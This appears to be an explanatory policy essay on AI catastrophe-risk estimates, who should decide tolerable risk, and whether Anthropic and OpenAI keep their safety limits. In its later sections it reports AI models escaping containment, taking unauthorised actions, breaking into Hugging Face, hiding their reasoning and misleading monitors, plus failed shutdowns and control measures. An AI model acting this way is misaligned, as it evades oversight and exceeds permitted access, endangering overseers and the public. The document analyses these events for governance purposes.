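Many published estimates of the danger from AI are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures of 10% to 20% from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks any number is a wild guess and considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

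These are personal judgements, and they do not all describe the same event. Some refer to extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They often lack a time period or assume that someone builds superintelligence. If the chance of extinction is 10% once superintelligence exists, and there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century, the overall chance is 5%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

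Even a large error in the estimates would not close the gap. If a 10% estimate were 1,000 times too high and the true risk were spread evenly over 50 years, it would be about 1 in 500,000 a year, still 200 times the looser of Russell's limits. To show that the risk is within that limit, a sceptic needs positive reasons to think that the chance is tiny, and dismissing the estimates as guesses does not supply them. Nor does LeCun's comparison, because something can be much less likely than nuclear war and still far more likely than one in 100 million a year.

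The gap does not settle the question for someone who reasons as Jones does. With a risk aversion of 2, a 10% risk is twice the cut-off if AI only speeds up growth, but about a third of the cut-off if AI also halves the death rate. Two people could agree on the danger and the method but disagree about whether the risk is tolerable, because one expects a cure for ageing that safer tools could not deliver.

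The gap also does not show that any particular model is too dangerous to release. Most of the estimates are of the risk from systems more powerful than today's, built by many developers over many years, rather than the risk that one release adds.

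## Who should decide how much AI risk is tolerable?

Even with better estimates of an AI system's risks and benefits, people could still disagree about whether to release it, because they might have different views on when one group may endanger another.

Suppose a company releases a model worldwide. Its 100 million users each gain $200 a year ($20 billion in total), and the model raises everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million. In a population of 8 billion, 800 more people would be expected to die each year. Valuing each death at $7 million puts the harm at $5.6 billion, less than a third of the gains. The added risk to each person is a tenth of the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But users make up only 1.25% of the population, so about 790 of the 800 expected deaths would be among people who gain nothing from the model. More accurate figures would not by themselves show that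 the users' gains justify those deaths.

Representatives of AI developers, the nuclear industry and aviation discussed risk thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's summary, they acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a numerical limit can hide. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, the 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, a level of risk that MIT says is intolerable under most established frameworks. However, the study's definition of a catastrophe includes $100 billion of damage, a fifth of what cybercrime already costs in a year. Whether a 10% chance of such a loss is intolerable depends on who would pay for it and what they would get in return.

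The same experts thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to these risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. Aviation and nuclear power have a similar split, but MIT notes that in those industries, mandatory standards and legal liability put pressure on those responsible.

### When may one person put another at risk?

The philosopher Hansson (2003) points out in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that most moral theories deal with actions whose outcomes people can know in advance. One way to extend these theories to risk is to combine the probabilities and values of the possible outcomes, as a calculation of expected harm does. Hansson argues that this does not solve the problem. He starts from a "prima facie" right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it.

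If nothing could override this right, nobody could drive, because every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. Hansson allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears the risk. Driving might qualify, since pedestrians also rely on buses, ambulances and deliveries. In the example above, the exception would not cover the risk the model poses to most of the world, because the $20 billion goes to other people.

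In *Risk* (2013), Hansson adds that many risk assessments contain moral values that someone needs to identify and state openly. One such value in the example is the assumption that a gain to a user can cancel out a death among non-users.

### Four ways to justify a worldwide release

The company could try to get everyone's **actual consent**. Its users might agree to the risk when they sign up, but the other 7.9 billion people have no contract with it. Even if 99% of the world agreed, the model would also endanger the 80 million people who refused. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described the spread of AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

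**Hypothetical consent** asks what reasonable people would agree to. In one version, they do not know whether they will be among the model's users. The average gain is $2.50 a year per person, while a 1 in 10 million risk of death costs 70 cents if a life is valued at the same $7 million. People who go by averages would agree to the release, but those who care most about whoever ends up worst off might refuse, because someone could die without ever using the model. This is a weak justification because the company can get the answer it wants by choosing how its imaginary people reason.

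A third approach requires **fair shares of the benefit**. The users could pay each non-user 70 cents a year and still keep about $14.5 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that they could pay, but Hansson's exception requires that the people at risk actually benefit. Participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools could spread the benefits more fairly, but they would not help anyone the model killed, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no benefits to share.

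With **democratic authorisation**, a release can go ahead without everyone's agreement, because those who lose the vote have had a say and can try to change the decision later. But if the US government approves an American company's release, it represents only about 4% of the world's population. A majority could also vote to put a minority in serious danger, so this approach still needs an upper limit on the risk to any one person.

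Cremer and Kemp want democratic deliberation to play a larger part in decisions about extreme risks. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and would be unlikely to result from random selection. That definition also fits the leaders of an AI company. They concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but think it dangerous to rely on one when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

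Fair shares and democratic authorisation are the most practical of the four, and they work better together because combining them gives people both a say and a share of the benefit, which neither guarantees alone.

### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. The table shows the three statements with the most agreement, the three with the most disagreement, and the other answers on who should set thresholds.

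| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. | 1.54 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deploying it. | 1.49 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds. | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together. | −0.03 |
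| Governments alone should set them. | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks. | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually. | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them. | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks. Participants were neutral about governments and companies sharing the decision, for example with governments setting outer limits and companies setting individual thresholds. The lack of support is surprising because HSE's system works roughly this way. Participants may have doubted that this arrangement would give anyone else a say.

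The survey reflects the views of people in AI policy better than those of people worldwide. Invitations went to 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of the respondents who gave their details, about two-thirds lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and 65% were men. Academia, government, companies and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of this group.

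The mix of participants affects the averages. Participants from companies gave a score of only 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Participants also wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason for experts to estimate the risk, but a weaker reason for them to decide whether other people should bear it.

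Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Agreement was also much weaker on the details. Participants were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because they doubted the risk estimates. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

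Forty-five people took part in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, and at least three of them had also taken the survey. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight emphasised public consultation. The organisers advertised the consultation on the OECD's AI website, by email and on LinkedIn, so it probably reached few people who did not already follow the subject.

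### What Australians said they would accept

Surveys of the general public can reach people whom such consultations miss. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey in which Noetel and his colleagues asked 933 Australians how much risk they would accept.

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be | 94% expected them to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
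| A 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| Trust in technology companies to ensure AI safety | 23% trusted them |

The answers about trade-offs are the most informative, because people had to weigh a risk against a benefit. Under Bostrom's simplest comparison, which counts only years of life, a 33% chance of death is acceptable in return for 20 more years. Half of these Australians refused a 1% chance of catastrophe even when the benefits included a solution to climate change, so a company that relied on Bostrom's reasoning could not claim that the public shared it.

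The answer about aviation is harder to turn into a limit because Noetel gives the risk of death per flight, at 1 in 30 million, and using AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If that were each person's yearly risk from AI, it would be far below HSE's broadly acceptable level. If it were the risk from each request, someone who made ten requests a day would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 8,200, above HSE's upper limit for the public. Many people may have meant only that they wanted AI to be very safe. Noetel's claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying also relies on comparing recorded deaths with forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

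People also find small probabilities difficult to judge. One commenter on the forum post *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about an earlier survey in the same series, doubted that most people could judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10% well. The form of a question can make this worse. In the survey for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people rated the chance of AI causing human extinction "in the next decade or two" on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times their estimate.

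Survey results also depend on the options offered. *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025), from the Australian charity Minderoo, let people choose strict rules "even if it slows down innovation", minimal rules that leave matters to the market, or a balanced approach, which was the most popular. When Minderoo (2026) made people choose between strict and minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones, so a politician could claim public support for either a balanced approach or strict rules.

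Surveys like these can show that people would put up with a delay, or that they distrust whoever makes the decision now, but they cannot set a limit by themselves. Someone who rejects a 1% risk might accept 0.1%, or no risk at all, and Australians cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil. As with the League of Women Voters survey that Fischhoff conducted in 1978, the answers are evidence for whoever makes the decision. They also don't show who should make it. According to Melbourne Business School, 80% of Australians expect oversight of AI by the government and existing regulators, 77% expect regulation shared with industry and 76% expect international laws, so a majority expects each of the three.

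### Companies and courts

AI companies know the most about their models and can act the fastest. The main objection to letting them decide is that they profit from a release while other people bear most of the risk. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September 2026, President Trump brought top executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. If every company sets its own limit, the public is exposed to whatever risk the least cautious company will tolerate.

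Courts are independent of AI companies and can hear from the people who were harmed. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent that damage, and mandatory insurance would make it pay some of the cost in advance. MIT lists liability and mandatory insurance among the safety incentives used in other industries.

Courts usually decide liability after the harm, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company and its insurers can pay at most $1 trillion, their expected loss is only $1 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the other nine-tenths of the harm. Insurers also decide which risks they can afford to cover, not which risks the public should bear. Liability therefore works best for harms that the company and its insurers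 can pay for.

### National regulators

A national regulator can demand evidence before a release and refuse permission, and voters can remove the government that appointed it. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

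The American government showed how quickly it could act on 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, when it issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive also illustrates the main problem with leaving the decision to one country. Foreigners have no vote on American policy, yet they could lose the benefits of a model and still face much of the risk from its use in America, because an epidemic or a runaway AI system would affect people regardless of nationality.

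A government may also tolerate more risk because it wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors, and much of the extra danger would fall on other countries. National regulators are still the strongest candidates to decide how much risk to tolerate when the harms stay mostly within their borders, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

### The call for a global framework

For harms that cross borders, an international body would come closest to representing everyone at risk. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also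 argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a say in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. People trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, he said, because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Political interest has grown, with 135 leaders raising concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

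An international body's biggest weakness is enforcement. The UN cannot make the United States or China hold back a model, and neither country signed the much weaker Paris Call earlier that month. In September, Guterres had warned that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A framework that the leading AI powers could ignore would have the same fault. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to finish the work (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

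International bodies also represent governments, some of them unelected. Shared testing methods would not by themselves lead countries to agree on a risk limit, because a poor country that needs better medicine may reasonably tolerate more risk than a rich one.

Governments could set a shared upper limit only for harms that spread across borders and let each country decide about the rest. A country could then accept a riskier medical chatbot for its own patients, but it could not impose risk on its neighbours by allowing a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

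## Do AI companies keep to their limits when it costs them?

In most cases, AI companies still decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. A promise to stop costs them nothing while their models are far below the limit, but in 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI came close enough to the limit to make such promises expensive to keep. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long delay could have driven away investors as well as customers.

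### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

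One reason, according to Anthropic (2026), was that nobody could be certain when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

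Competition mattered too. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who wrote that the new policy avoided tying the company "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, however much he wanted to, when he heard them sing.

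Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though in February the company said its current models did not yet require outside review.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. Before it reached the levels where it expected safeguards to be much harder to provide, it dropped its promise to pause. The company was open about the change, but a limit that a company keeps only while the cost is reasonable gives the public little protection from the most dangerous models.

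According to Zvi Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The statement said that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so they may have objected more to what they saw as hypocrisy than to the lack of a pause.

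### A model for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction because it set no threshold for cyberattacks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

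On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the usual trend would not have produced a model this good at exploiting flaws until about November, so defenders had about two months to prepare instead of seven. The public's safety therefore depended mainly on the new safeguards. Anthropic had been more careful than its policy required, but because the policy set no limit on hacking ability, it also set no condition the company had to meet before ending the restriction.

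### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a limit for hacking, the critical level, at which it calls for safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face when it found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller tests, and many other jobs involving Astra could not resume until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

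OpenAI seems to have done roughly what its limit required, but the pause also benefited the company. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face break-in as a second reason for the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have stopped the training.

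Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by 1 September.

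Anthropic paused within months of withdrawing its promise to pause. This suggests that a company may act responsibly without a binding commitment, at least for a few weeks and after a public incident. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the pause or checked whether it lasted long enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

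### A failed shutdown and a second pause

On 20 September an unreleased OpenAI research model, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who received its most serious kind of alert had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

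OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped, so it gave up some work it had already paid for.

OpenAI had not published a limit on the chance of an escape, but it did have a safety case. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model had no way to reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Because OpenAI had written these assumptions down, it knew when the first proved false that its argument for continuing no longer held. A company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable" could have argued that it still was, since the escape seems to have done little damage.

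OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to continually test the containment, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its safety case guidelines, published in September, cover the investigation of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards. OpenAI still judges for itself whether the evidence is good enough for its staff to start using a model.

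### Models that never leave the company

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed sources, so the report cannot show how common this view is. The sources said the models had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

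OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. As Mills reports the replies, neither company said what finding would make it stop.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would make misuse by the public much harder, but a limit on public release does not cover what happens inside a company. Unreleased models were responsible for both the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape. Anthropic likewise replied to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

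Anterola and colleagues estimated that restricting a model to its developer's staff would cut the added harm from cyberattacks to almost nothing, but they counted only crimes that people commit with a model's help and left out break-ins that a model carries out against its operators' wishes. Thieves could also steal an internal model, and the company could use the model to build a more dangerous one sooner.

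Outsiders also know less about internal models. *After Mythos*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for the American government to have more insight into how companies protect them (IAPS). Internal use also weakens the case for tolerating the risk, because people outside the company would still face some of the danger but would get fewer of the benefits.

### Are these still limits?

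Critics can argue that AI companies can avoid breaking their own limits by loosening them as their models become more capable. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 29 months before February 2026, and then five between 24 February and 8 July, counting the versions that Anthropic lists and the July revision. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that it first suspected a model of reaching the critical level for hacking. On this reading, the limits describe what a company is already willing to do, and the company will change them again when the next model would exceed them.

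Others argue that companies should revise limits that began as guesses. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models could do little more than chat, and it deliberately left the higher safety levels mostly undefined. Safety regulators also revise their limits, as HSE did with its nuclear guidance, though HSE did not profit from the plants it regulated. Supporters of revision add that a company acting alone achieves little. If five developers contributed equally to a danger, one that stopped would reduce it by at most a fifth and bear the whole cost of stopping.

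These two defences of revision justify different changes to a limit, but not removing it altogether. If a threshold was a bad guess, the company should replace it with a better one. If acting alone is pointless, the company can promise to pause when its main competitors do, under outside checks.

Outsiders could look for several kinds of evidence to tell the readings apart.

| Evidence | If limits merely follow the models | If companies are learning |
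|---|---|---|
| Direction of revisions | Nearly all of them loosen the rules. | Some tighten the rules and delay products. |
| Timing | Changes come when a finished model is over the limit. | Changes come before anyone knows which model they will affect. |
| Stated reason | The company points to its competitors. | The company points to test results or incidents that others can check. |
| Competitors accept the same limit | The company finds a new reason to refuse. | The company restores its promise. |

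Just a few revisions could be strong evidence of whether a company is changing its rules because it is learning or to make room for its next model. Suppose the first kind of company loosens its rules in half of its revisions, and the second kind in nine out of ten. Five loosening revisions in a row would then be about 19 times as likely from the second company (0.9<sup>5</sup> ÷ 0.5<sup>5</sup>). If only three of the five loosened the rules, that record would be about four times as likely from the first. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, so outsiders can do much of this count.

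By these tests, the direction of Anthropic's February revision fits the first reading, and its reasons partly do. Its timing does not, because the company had not yet reached the levels it was worried about. OpenAI's new training rules fit the second reading better, since they are stricter and respond to incidents, though the company had little choice after such public failures. The most informative case would be a company holding back a finished, profitable model because of a limit it had published, without an incident or outside pressure. The restriction on Mythos Preview came closest, but no published limit required it.

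AI companies' argument that they cannot act alone may soon be tested. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. If a government offers such a mechanism and they turn it down, their argument will be much less convincing.

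### What would make a limit bind

A company that cared only about money would keep to a limit if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the limit

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. A $1 billion penalty would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 10%.

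Outside audits raise the chance that a company is caught exceeding its limits. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law relies on audits and tests for severe risks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that the methods do not exist yet and that there are not enough certified assessors. The American advocacy group ARI concludes that the government should provide the checks itself until a private market develops, and should keep the power to act if private auditors fail.

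*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have the government set the limits as well as check them, so a company could not loosen a limit just because its newest model had reached it. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal copies the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's safety levels for biological laboratories.

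Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal staff already do at large banks, nuclear plants and weapons factories. This would help especially with internal models, because an examiner could check before a training run began that an automatic shutdown worked. But examiners would depend on the company's staff to explain its systems, and after a few years they might come to see the risks as the staff do. The proposal also allows only six months to publish the hazard levels, which seems too short if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the testing methods will take years to develop. A first version could still be useful if the agencies revised it on a fixed schedule rather than whenever a company had a model ready.

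Nobody else can enforce the limits that AI companies publish, whereas a licensing requirement would make it illegal to release a model without permission. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not "to approve or block deployments", as quoted by longform.social. According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Companies cannot design models to meet unpublished criteria, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a release for safety or for some other reason.

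A licence that applied only to release would also not cover internal use. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed what regulation lacked, including controls on training and internal deployment, a definition of acceptable risk, and a power to stop dangerous systems. American lawmakers have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests that a power to stop systems would need regular tests of the shutdown mechanism.

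Liability raises the penalty for breaking limits. The November proposal would punish companies that hide known risks, and it criticises legal protections for military suppliers that can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen. But if the law punished companies only for hiding known risks, they might prefer not to look for them. Liability therefore works better alongside compulsory tests, or with a rule that also covers risks a careful company would have found.

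All these measures work better when people without a stake in the release help choose the limit. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that makers of food and medicines cannot be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for AI, not just test whether a model has exceeded its developer's threshold.

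AI companies could also agree on a limit with one another, but antitrust law may hinder them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that this has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors who jointly delay their products can look like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. They would probably need a government's permission, and the government could require a published limit and resident examiners in return.
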